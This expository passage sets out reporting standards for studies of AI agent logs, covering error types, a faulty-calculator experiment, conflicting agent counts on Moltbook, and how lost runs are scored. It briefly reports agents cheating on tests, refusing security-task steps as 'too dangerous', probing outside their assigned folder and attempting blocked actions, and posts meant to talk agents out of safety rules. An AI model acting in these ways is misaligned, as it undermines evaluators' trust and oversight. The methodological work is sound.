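# Reporting standards for empirical studies of AI agent behaviour

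## How does a log of an agent's actions become a research finding?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. It pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a calculator, a web browser, a database search or a command line. Much of what researchers know about agents' behaviour comes from analysing records of their actions. A reporting standard for such research lists what a study must state so that others can check its findings: which agents and which attempts it counted, where each number came from and how accurate it is, and how results differ between groups. Epidemiologists have similar standards for observational studies.

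Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of several government institutes and research groups, uses a narrower definition that also requires the system to work in a loop and decide for itself how to do the task.

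### Agents, runs, harnesses and logs

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness, which is the software around the model, starts the run by sending the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text and often with a tool call. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer, a limit on steps or text length stops it, or a server fails.

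During a run, the harness records the messages, tool calls, tool results, timing, error codes and final status in a log. Other authors call a log a "trace" or "transcript", a harness a "scaffold", and a run a "session" or "trajectory".

A log records actions that the outcome doesn't show. When a coding agent finishes a task on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, it submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pull request doesn't show which files the agent read, whether it ran the tests, or what it did when they failed. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends that evaluators analyse logs to find measurement faults, including tests on which the model cheated.

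Studies of agents can produce more logs than researchers can read in full. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) analysed 6,390 logs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A single log from those tests could fill dozens of pages. The collection that Richards and colleagues assembled has 635,886 runs and more than 75 million log entries. Runs with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls each. Researchers therefore rely on instruments: a parser that extracts an answer, a rule that searches for a pattern, a second language model that acts as judge, or human raters who work on a sample.

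### Controlled evaluations and ordinary use

In a controlled evaluation, the researchers choose the tasks, build the harness and start the agent. They usually know the right answer, can repeat a run, and can break a tool on purpose to see what happens. However, Richards and colleagues note that logs from such tests, though complete, do not reflect how developers use agents, because the researchers chose the tasks.

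Logs from ordinary use record runs that people started for their own purposes, with no answer key, so researchers have to estimate success some other way. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the success of each run in *SWE-chat* from 0 to 100. The collection contains almost 18,000 runs by programmers who agreed to share their logs.

Numbers from the two settings can look comparable when they are not. Anthropic sets its own data beside an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI models can complete. METR estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only one stretch of uninterrupted work in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need for test tasks that involve no users, while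 Anthropic's is clock time for an agent whose users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, but then suggests that together they show people giving agents less latitude than the agents could handle. That inference is weak because an agent may work faster than a person and could finish a five-hour human task in well under 42 minutes.

### The chain from run to finding

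Survey researchers have long had terms for the errors that can arise between a person's opinion and a published percentage. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts these terms to the traces people leave on online platforms. It separates measurement errors, where a number fails to capture what it is supposed to measure, from representation errors, where the cases studied differ from the population the finding is about. The framework concerns human users, but it carries over well to logs of agents in ordinary use, which are also by-products that nobody designed for the study.

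An agent's run becomes a research finding in five steps. The harness records the run as a log, the researcher selects logs, an instrument labels them, a reporting rule turns the labels into a metric, and the researcher states a finding. Errors can occur at each step.

*Recording error* occurs when the log omits or misclassifies part of the run. Richards and colleagues found a spike in agent activity on GitHub between 24 November and 8 December 2025. Of the 54,299 runs in those two weeks, 35,080 were requests for a code review, a type that hardly occurs at any other time. They attribute the spike to GitHub briefly logging review requests as agent runs. A study that plotted runs per day without checking their type would have reported a surge in use. In the same data, 25.3% of runs lack the model's name. The software also shapes the behaviour it records, which Sen and colleagues call platform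 affordances error. For example, Claude Code users must by default approve each action. Anthropic finds that experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, but part of this rise may come from people changing a setting.

*Selection error* occurs when the chosen logs differ from the rest. The logs in *SWE-chat* reach researchers only if the programmer commits them together with some code, so a log is lost when the programmer throws away everything the agent produced. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. The mean success rating in the runs they have is 73.2. If an unknown share *a* of all runs is missing and each missing run would have scored zero, the true mean is (1 − *a*) × 73.2. That is 65.9 if 10% of runs are missing, 58.6 if 20% are missing and 51.2 if 30% are missing.

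The make-up of a sample can also change over time. Between the first release of *SWE-chat* in April 2026 and the second in September, the share of agent-written code that programmers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Over the same period, the number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of runs from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Readers therefore can't tell from the two figures for kept code alone whether the rise came from better agents or from a different sample.

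*Labelling error* comes from the instrument used to classify the logs. Dubois and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which models scored surprisingly low. They read some of the logs and saw agents decline key steps as "too dangerous", so they wrote a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few refusals but missed others, because models word refusals in many ways. They replaced the word search with a language model that sorted each run into one of four categories. At first this judge sometimes carried on with the task instead of grading the run. Later they had to widen one category to include agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable. Each version of the scanner would have produced a different refusal rate from the same logs.

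*Aggregation error* comes from the reporting rule and can occur even when every label is right. Baumann and colleagues publish two figures for how much agent-written code survives. Both have the same numerator, the agent's lines that the programmer committed. The figure is 59.4% when the denominator is every line the agent ever wrote, including lines it later replaced itself, and 65.4% when the denominator is only the lines left at the end of the agent's work. Either figure can be appropriate, depending on the question, but "the share of agent code that survives" could refer to both.

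The unit of analysis, or what is counted, can also distort a finding. Anthropic could not reliably group requests from its business customers into runs, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and found that nearly half were in software engineering. An agent that makes 200 small edits counts 100 times as much in that sample as one that finishes in two calls. The figure is therefore a share of tool calls, which Anthropic says need not match the distribution of agents or their uses.

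The last type of error is *inference error*, in which researchers conclude more than the metric supports. Anthropic treats the time Claude Code works before stopping as a sign of autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic cautions that faster models shorten the time, harder tasks lengthen it, and the user base was growing and changing throughout. The finding also may not hold for other groups of users. The median time was about 45 seconds among all interactive users of Claude Code, but about 20 seconds in the later sample that Baumann and colleagues collected from programmers who share their logs.

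### An experiment with a faulty calculator

In ordinary use, several of these errors can occur at once and are hard to tell apart. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, built a setting simple enough to isolate the instrument. Their agents solve arithmetic word problems with a calculator. The instructions tell the model to use the calculator and do not mention that it can be wrong. On each call, the harness has a 15% probability of replacing the correct result with a plausible wrong one. It raises or lowers a whole number by one or two, or swaps two neighbouring digits, and it shifts a fraction by 5%.

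A pilot gave 30 problems to each of six models. The main experiment ran eight models on 500 problems twice, with different random faults each time, for up to 1,000 runs per model. For every call, the log stores the expression, the true result, the result the calculator returned and a flag for the fault. Adeniji and colleagues tested their apparatus by replaying every recorded tool call from 10,881 runs, and got identical results each time.

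A second task requires calculations that models cannot do without tools, such as computing the energy of a molecule, whereas they can multiply small numbers unaided. Five models answer 280 chemistry questions with three tools: one to look up a molecule, one to retrieve a property such as its energy, and the same calculator. Each tool again fails with a probability of 15%.

Three automatic detectors then label the runs:

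- The outcome check takes the number after the last "final answer" line and compares it with the known solution.
- The verification detector looks for a calculation that the agent had already sent to the calculator in an earlier step. If it finds one, it labels the run as re-checked. If it finds only a phrase such as "double-check", it records that the agent claimed to check.
- The propagation detector searches the 30 steps after each fault for the wrong value and the true one. It labels the wrong value as used, replaced or, if neither number turns up, inconclusive.

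One pilot run by Claude Opus 4.8 shows how these labels can diverge. The agent asks the calculator for 2 × 3, and the calculator returns 5. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent uses 6 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy. The rest of the solution builds on 6, and the final answer is right.

The outcome check records a success. The propagation detector finds the 6 and labels the wrong value as replaced. The verification detector finds no repeated calculation and records no check. All three have applied their rules correctly, but somebody who saw only the first label would think the tool had worked and the run was uneventful, and somebody who saw only the third might conclude that the agent accepts whatever the calculator returns. Adeniji and colleagues call what happened in this run a silent tool-output override.

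Whether the verification label is wrong depends on whether "verification" means running the tool again or comparing its result with another source. The agent did not rerun the tool, but it may have made such a comparison, which the rule cannot represent. The log is not enough to tell, because some providers withhold part of a model's reasoning, and the model may have noticed the mistake in the withheld part. For the same reason, Adeniji and colleagues treat their counts of silent overrides as upper bounds for models with withheld reasoning.

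Such cases were common in the main experiment, where silent overrides made up 260 of the 460 faults that the propagation detector could classify for this model. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the detectors themselves, so the audit exposes gaps in their own rules. They expect similar gaps in other people's harnesses but have not tested any. Earlier work had shown that models sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of a tool's output. The experiment adds a worked example of how a label can follow its rule exactly and still mislead readers about the run.

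Suppose a paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 re-checked its calculator in 2 of 30 runs, as the verification detector found in the pilot. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know which runs were counted, how re-checks were measured, and whether the total hides differences between subject areas. The 30 runs used the first 30 problems of a standard collection and a single set of random faults, and none were lost. In the main experiment, however, server errors removed about a third of another model's runs. The detector counts only repeated calculations, and human reviewers agreed with its labels only modestly more than would be expected by chance. Several models that often re-ran a faulty calculation in arithmetic never did so in chemistry.

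## Which agents does a study describe, and how many are there?

The target population of a study is the set of agents or runs that its finding is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the researchers draw their cases, such as a platform's register of accounts or a public archive of posts. Readers need to know both because the frame can leave out part of the population or include entries that don't belong to it. They also need to know the unit of analysis, or they can mistake a count of one unit, such as accounts, for a count of another, such as agents.

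In the sentence "We studied 200 agents", "agents" can mean accounts, configured agents, underlying models or runs. Accounts are entries in a platform's database and may have no program behind them. A configured agent is a model with its own instructions, tools and memory. One underlying model can power thousands of configured agents, and one agent can make hundreds of runs. In the calculator experiment, Adeniji and colleagues ran each of eight models up to 1,000 times in a single configuration, so readers could count either eight agents or almost 8,000.

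Registers of agents make poor sampling frames when registration costs little. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, and reports that three blockchains held about 173,000 registered agents by 13 May 2026. About 98,000 of them had a valid registration file (83.3% of those on BSC, 29.3% on Ethereum and 26.9% on Base), and even a valid file doesn't prove that the agent has ever done anything.

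### Counting the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topic-based communities, where agents post, comment and vote. Humans are only supposed to watch. Its best-known posts showed agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Researchers soon published studies of this "agent society".

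Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's machine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs a file that instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The agent reads the feed, may comment or write a post, and stops until the next round. This schedule is known as the heartbeat.

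The security company Wiz found Moltbook's entire database open to the public, which gave direct evidence of who owned the accounts. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counts about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register and could not check whether an agent was an AI. The number of agents per owner also varied hugely. According to a Russian news report, Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, the security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with one OpenClaw agent. Moltbook was claiming about 1.4 million agents at the time, so he may have created about a third of them.

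Moltbook claimed millions of agents, but far fewer accounts wrote anything. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days, using a public archive that other researchers built by monitoring the site. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, covers 55,932 agents over fourteen days. A news report, The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, compares a claimed 2.6 million agents with nearly 39,000 active authors in another study's dataset. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) finds 175,036 over 61 days. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that the platform was claiming 2.8 million by the time Meta bought it.

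| Count | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered accounts | End of January 2026 | Wiz |
| About 17,000 | Human owners of those accounts | End of January 2026 | Wiz |
| 27,269 | Accounts in a public archive | 28 January to 5 February | Zhang and colleagues |
| 55,932 | Accounts in Li's dataset | Fourteen days to 10 February | Li |
| 120,811 | Accounts that wrote a post | 27 January to 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
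| 175,036 | Accounts found through the site's interface | 27 January to 29 March | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| 2.8 million | Registered accounts, as the platform claimed | March 2026 | TechRadar |

Each of these counts appears somewhere as the number of "agents", and any per-agent rate changes with the count chosen as the denominator. The posts that Zhang and colleagues collected average 5.0 per account in their archive. Dividing the same posts by the Wiz counts gives 8.1 per human owner and 0.09 per registered account.

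The frames also differ in what they capture. An earlier dataset by Li covers ten days at about the same time as the nine-day archive, but has a third fewer posts (91,792) and 17% more comments (405,707). The site's interface returned only about 100 comments per request, so long discussions were hard to collect in full. The population also turned over quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 accounts with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the data ended. A study of the first nine days therefore describes largely different accounts from a study of the whole period to March.

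### How researchers inferred human control

*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners shape what their agents post by writing the configuration files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners leave their agents more latitude than others. An owner can also tell an agent to post something specific. Wiz found that humans could post under an agent's name without going through the agent, using a simple web request. Public data does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have looked for indirect signs.

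The time of day when agents are active is one sign of human involvement. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They took this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively, since agents don't need sleep. The cycle does suggest that people play some part, but it doesn't show that they run most agents interactively. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so even an agent that follows its checklist unprompted will stop posting when the owner shuts the laptop. A minority of human-driven accounts could also produce a cycle in the total while the rest posted around the clock.

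Li tried to classify individual accounts by how regularly they posted, reasoning that an agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Accounts with a value below 0.5 were classified as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

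In the latest draft, dated 12 February 2026, 15.3% of the classified accounts are autonomous, 54.8% are human-influenced and 29.9% are mixed. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, which was 9,838 of the 55,932. The other 82% have no label. A draft from five days earlier had given a different split:

| | Draft of 7 February | Draft of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 22,020 | 55,932 |
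| Days covered | 10 | 14 |
| Posts needed for classification | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to leaving out the times of comments and to the longer period, in which accounts that had looked regular turned out to be irregular. In the earlier draft, irregular accounts more often belonged to Twitter users without followers (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular accounts) and scored higher on signs of human influence in their text. Li presented this agreement as validation of the timing method. In the later draft neither relationship is statistically significant, so neither still supports the method. Li calls the result informative because it suggests that the signals measure different things, which may be true.

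Irregular timing also has other explanations. The heartbeat makes an agent check the site regularly, but the agent decides whether to post, so its posts can be irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues computed the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts, using posts and comments together, and found 99 of them irregular. They concluded that these accounts were automated, because the actions came in bursts, often less than a second apart. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A person may well have written and started a script that posts this way, so such an account can be both "automated" and "human-influenced". Its irregular timing therefore cannot show whether a person or a program chose the words.

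### The 44-hour shutdown

Li's main remaining evidence comes from an unplanned outage. After the security failure, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset all agents' access keys, so owners had to reconnect them by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

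The comparison is weaker than it looks because both percentages and their test statistic already appeared in the earlier draft. The overall share of irregular accounts in the latest draft is 54.8%, so the baseline of 36.9% is out of date, and the 87.7% presumably rests on the old classification too. The latest draft also gives two explanations that can't both be right. In another passage, Li states that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before human operators returned, and gives an autonomous share of 47.9% for 3 to 6 February. The two percentages could both be right, since they cover different periods.

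The shutdown may have produced some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, six times before the shutdown and six times after it. The intervals between its posts are ten of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean is 7.6 hours, the standard deviation is 11.5, and the coefficient of variation is 1.5. Unless Li removed the intervals that span the shutdown, the method would label this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced.

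Even with corrected figures, the test would show only which agents had attentive owners. An owner who reconnects an agent within six hours may have written all of its posts or none of them.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The evidence for coordination is stronger. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments. That is 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in the earlier dataset, and about 29% of the 447,043 in the later one. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% date from 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

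Four unrelated agents are unlikely to behave like this, so they very likely shared a script. Li argues that one person controlled all four, but acknowledges that their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which counts against a single operator. A person could have started the flood of comments and used a language model with a range of prompts to write them. The exact share is also uncertain, because 39% of the comments in the later dataset have no author's name.

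Zhang and colleagues looked for coordination across the whole site and found signs of it in 3,734 accounts, or 13.7%. The signs were similar names, activity at the same times and duplicate text. In the largest operation, 136 account names posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. Similar names or schedules can arise by chance or from a shared template, so some of the 3,734 accounts may be independent. But all three checks would miss an owner who gave each account a different name and prompt.

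### What this means for claims about an agent society

Claims about spontaneity are the most affected. Zhang and colleagues write that agents "spontaneously develop" governance, economies and religion within days. They counted keywords in posts, which can show that the accounts discussed these subjects. But they can't rule out that owners wrote the posts, requested them or put the ideas into a configuration file, so the study doesn't show that agents came up with the ideas unprompted. They also interpret the daily cycle to mean that people ran most of the agents interactively.

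Li claims the opposite, that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, but this is also stronger than the evidence supports. Li traced six popular themes to their first authors and attributes four to people, three of them because the first author's timing was irregular. For the fourth, hostility to humanity, the first author's timing was mixed, and Li relies on a sevenfold drop in such posts after the restart. But many agents active before the shutdown never came back, so a theme could fade even if no human had written it.

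Claims about what agents reward are also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored six times as high as normal posts. They detected 15,915 attacks with an average score of 309, or at most 4.9 million points altogether. Four of these posts supply 2.77 million points, more than half of the total. They have the highest scores on the whole site, between 586,000 and 731,000 each. Such scores are implausible for an archive of 27,269 agents, and one post on the site contained working code for casting many votes at once. The sixfold difference may reflect vote manipulation more than agents' tastes.

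Findings about the site as a whole are more reliable. Three studies measured how often accounts return each other's comments and found rates of 4.1%, 3.3% and 1.1%, all far below the 20% to 60% they cite for human networks. These rates describe traffic on Moltbook well, but they are weak evidence about how agents treat one another, because the four flooding accounts alone added a great many one-way comments and an exchange between two accounts may involve only one owner. The platform's instructions also affect what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents hardly voted on comments, and they point out that the heartbeat checklist had never made voting an explicit step.

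Some authors have narrowed their claims accordingly. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to text that its coding rules flag as agent-like, because nobody had checked that the accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) says its results should be read as patterns on Moltbook, not as clean evidence about independent agents. By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes over two million registered agents and "no human users in the interaction loop".

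### A cohort with a known population

Researchers who create their own agents avoid most of these problems. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrow the cohort study from epidemiology, which follows a defined group over time and records what its members do and what happens to them. They compare an agent to a person and its underlying model to that person's genes, and they report the study with reference to STROBE, a guideline for observational studies in medicine.

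One study created 200 agents from nine models by five developers, choosing developers roughly in proportion to their share of real-world use. Each agent started with an empty notebook and kept notes as it worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. This produced 3,600 runs, and none were lost.

The study tests whether curious agents are more likely to overstep their assignment. Each task came with a folder of files, and the instructions listed the ones the agent needed. Opening any other file in the folder counted as curiosity. Going outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the system blocked counted as probing. Agents showed curiosity in 834 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). The logs were scored by fixed rules, and a human reviewer who checked 50 tasks gave all of them the same scores.

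The main result is an odds ratio of 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 3.55. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 15% of agents that had shown no curiosity went on to probe, an odds ratio of 1.96 would mean that about 26% of agents that had shown curiosity did so. The ends of the interval correspond to 16% and 39%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one. The estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. Since nobody assigned curiosity to the agents, some other factor, such as what an agent had written in its notebook, could have caused both behaviours.

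Jiang and Colditz write that their findings show "what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave". Choosing developers by market share makes the models resemble those in use, but it doesn't make the tasks, tools, instructions or permissions more realistic. The 18% rate in particular depends on this setting and would probably change if, say, the folder contained more tempting files. The link between curiosity and probing might hold more widely, but this is a hypothesis that researchers would have to test by observing deployed agents.

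### Why 3,600 runs carry less information than they seem to

Eighteen runs by one agent tell a researcher less than one run by each of eighteen agents, because runs by the same agent tend to resemble each other. Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two runs by the same agent are no more alike than runs by different agents, and 1 if an agent always does the same thing. With *m* runs per agent, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the design effect:

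design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With 18 runs per agent and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.3 = 6.1. The 3,600 runs therefore give as much information about the overall rate of probing as 3,600 / 6.1 ≈ 590 independent runs would. The 95% margin of error around the 18% rate widens from 1.2 percentage points to 3.1.

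The published counts suggest that 0.3 is, if anything, too low for probing. If all runs were independent, about 6 of the 200 agents would have finished 18 tasks without probing once, but 128 did. Even if the other 72 had all probed equally often, which would make the differences between agents as small as the counts allow, ρ would be about 0.35 and the effective sample size about 520.

The formula applies to simple rates, and the loss can be larger or smaller for an odds ratio. Jiang and Colditz deal with the problem by clustering their standard errors by agent, so the calculation treats agents, not single runs, as the independent observations. A study that ignored the clustering could report a much too narrow interval. On Moltbook, the clusters would include owners as well as accounts.

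### Nine models remain nine

The 200 agents are not independent either, since an average of about 22 share each model. Jiang and Colditz's second cohort had 106 agents built on the same nine models, and 30% of their answers were wrong or missing. If the agents had failed independently, two of them working on the same task would have had different outcomes about 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Pairs with the same model had different outcomes 19% of the time, so their results were far from identical but much more alike than they would have been if the agents had failed independently.

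This limits what a study can say about AI models in general. If each model contributes the same number of agents, the variance of an average behaviour is roughly

σ²(models) / 9 + σ²(agents) / 200 + σ²(runs) / 3,600

where each σ² measures how much behaviour varies at that level. Creating 20,000 agents would make the terms for agents and runs negligible, but the term for models would stay the same. Suppose the true rate of probing varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The estimate for models in general then has a standard error of at least 20 / √9 = 6.7 points, however many agents the researchers run. Only more models would reduce it, and models from the same developer probably add less than new ones from elsewhere.

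If the researchers want to describe only the nine models they tested, they leave out the term for models. Jiang and Colditz's interval adjusts for the model and clusters by agent, so it reflects uncertainty only about agents built on those nine models.

### The same agent can give a different answer tomorrow

Repeating a run may change the result even when the researchers change nothing. Adeniji and colleagues ended up running 948 of their arithmetic questions twice under identical conditions, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, set to zero. Mistral-Large-3's two answers were both right or both wrong on 511 of 516 questions. For gpt-oss-20b, this was true of only 398 of 432, so about one question in thirteen changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The researchers conclude that a label of right or wrong from a single run is not a stable fact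 about how a model handles a question.

Repeated runs help to measure this variation, but they don't add new questions. The main experiment has up to 1,000 runs per model but only 500 questions. Adeniji and colleagues therefore also computed intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping both runs of a question together. A fault in the first calculator call lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, but the resampled interval for Gemma-4-31B's drop ran from −0.1 to 11.0 percentage points, which includes zero.

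An effect seen in a single run can also disappear on repetition. In another test, Adeniji and colleagues varied the limits on steps and text length for the model nemotron-3-ultra. With a limit of 50 steps, it solved 21 of 30 problems under the shorter text limit and 27 under the longer one. They then repeated both settings twice with different random faults. The model solved 27 problems both times under the shorter limit, and 25 and 26 under the longer one. Over all three runs, the averages were 25.0 for the shorter limit and 26.0 for the longer one. Part of the change may be due to the model's move to a different computer cluster before the repeats.

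## How many runs were started, lost and analysed?

A study usually analyses fewer runs than it starts. Servers fail, agents hit limits, and researchers leave some runs out. A flow count gives the number of runs at each stage:

- *Started:* all runs that the harness launched, including repeats.
- *Failed for technical reasons:* runs that ended early because of a server error, a crash or a bug in the harness.
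- *Stopped by a limit:* runs that used up their allowance of steps, text, time or money before the agent finished.
- *Excluded by the researchers:* runs that the researchers chose to leave out.
- *Analysed:* runs in the denominator of the published rate.

A run is censored if a technical failure or a limit ends it before anyone can observe its outcome. These two causes need separate counts because researchers set the limit as part of the test, whereas a technical failure is usually an accident.

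Even the number of runs started can be unclear. In the calculator experiment, Adeniji and colleagues report 1,000 runs for the model Mistral-Large-3, but the harness repeated 516 of them, so it started more than 1,500. From each pair, the researchers kept the earlier run unless it had ended in a server error and the repeat had finished. This rule did not depend on whether the answer was right.

Exclusions can also change a result. The model nemotron-3-ultra sometimes got stuck in a loop and called the calculator more than a hundred times. It used a wrong value from the calculator in 6.4% of the runs where the detector could classify a fault. Excluding runs that hit a limit or made more than 20 tool calls raises the figure to 8.3%. Adeniji and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see the effect of the exclusion.

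### Three ways to count a lost run

A reporting rule must count runs that failed for technical reasons as failures, drop them, or retry them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems, half of them easy and half hard. All 50 runs on the easy problems finish, and 45 are correct. On the hard problems, 25 runs crash, and 10 of the 25 that finish are correct. If the harness retries the crashed runs until they finish, and they succeed as often as the other runs on hard problems, they add 10 more correct answers.

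| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count lost runs as failures | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Drop lost runs | 55 / 75 | 73% |
| Retry lost runs until they finish | 65 / 100 | 65% |

Dropping the crashed runs gives the highest score because the crashes removed only hard problems. Retrying those runs brings the problems back, so it gives the best estimate if the crashes were accidents.

But retrying crashed runs can also inflate a score. An agent that solves a problem in half its runs and crashes in the other half would score 50% without retries and 94% with up to three. If the crashes come from the agent's own mistakes, the retries give it more attempts than other agents get.

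Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, supports all three rules, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains. By default, an error stops the whole evaluation. Users can instead tolerate some errors and leave those runs unscored, score whatever the agent did before the error, or retry the run a set number of times. The documentation warns that retries can shift the results and advises users to check whether retried runs turn out differently from the rest. Some runs hang on every attempt, so a retry rule also needs a stopping point.

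### An audit of 50 repositories

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format for publishing logs alongside scores, and also examines how existing software handles failures. In April 2026, the researchers downloaded a fixed version of each of 50 code repositories and read the code that turns runs into scores. They chose repositories from several categories, including coding benchmarks, tests of web agents, general evaluation tools and software for training models. Each repository had to be actively maintained and use its own code to compute a number that a paper might cite.

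None of the 50 showed how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped beside the headline score. Masters and colleagues rated each repository by how badly it hid failures:

| Rating | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows all failures alongside the results | 0 |
| 1 | Logs failures, but leaves them out of the denominator without counting them by type | 9 |
| 2 | Handles failures in a way that readers cannot detect from the published results | 31 |
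| 3 | Lets failures change the headline number | 11 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in two of its tests.

In a simplified summary of these ratings, Masters and colleagues say that 11 entries absorb failures into the score, 31 drop them with no visible counter, and 9 log them elsewhere. But Aider, a coding tool among the 31, keeps crashed runs in the denominator and counts them as failures. VisualWebArena, a test of web agents among the 11, drops a task if the model judging the answer replies in an unexpected form. The ratings therefore show how serious and how hidden the problem is, but not how many repositories use each rule.

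The audit also doesn't show how much these rules distort published results, because it covers what the code does, and researchers can still count and report failures themselves. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how common the rules are in agent software in general. "Popular" is a loose description of the repositories, which range from about 160 to more than 40,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

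The criticism seems slightly too harsh in at least one case. Masters and colleagues write that Inspect silently hides failures if users tell it to tolerate errors. According to UK AISI, Inspect then prints a warning and shows it in the log viewer. But a reader who sees only the score in a paper would miss the warning.

Different programs can also treat the same failure differently. Masters and colleagues compared the code of four programs that work with SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents fix real problems in software projects, to work out what each would do if the container, the isolated environment in which the tests run, timed out halfway through. The official program counts a failure. The program called verifiers may retry and recover. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent leave the problem out of the submission, so it isn't counted in the denominator. If an agent solved 250 of 500 problems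 and timed out on 50 others, its score would be 50.0% under the official rule and 55.6% if the timeouts were left out. It could reach 60% if all 50 were retried and passed.

### How 50 missing submissions changed a comparison

Masters and colleagues then measured the effect on two real sets of results from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the benchmark. Both sets used GPT-4o, but one used the SWE-agent harness and the other used Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4.

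Agentless leads SWE-agent by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are excluded. The lead shrinks because SWE-agent had many more missing submissions, so excluding them raises its score by about 2.6 points and Agentless's by only 0.3.

That difference is about as large as the noise in a single set of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. More runs would reduce this noise but wouldn't remove the effect of the counting rule as long as one harness more often fails to submit than the other.

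How to treat the missing submissions depends on why they are missing. SWE-agent's code deletes a run's entry if the run exceeds its cost limit, so some of the 50 may be problems on which the agent spent its whole budget without finding a solution. It would be fair to count those as failures. If a run was lost because a server went down, it would be fairer to retry it.

### Lost runs in the calculator experiment

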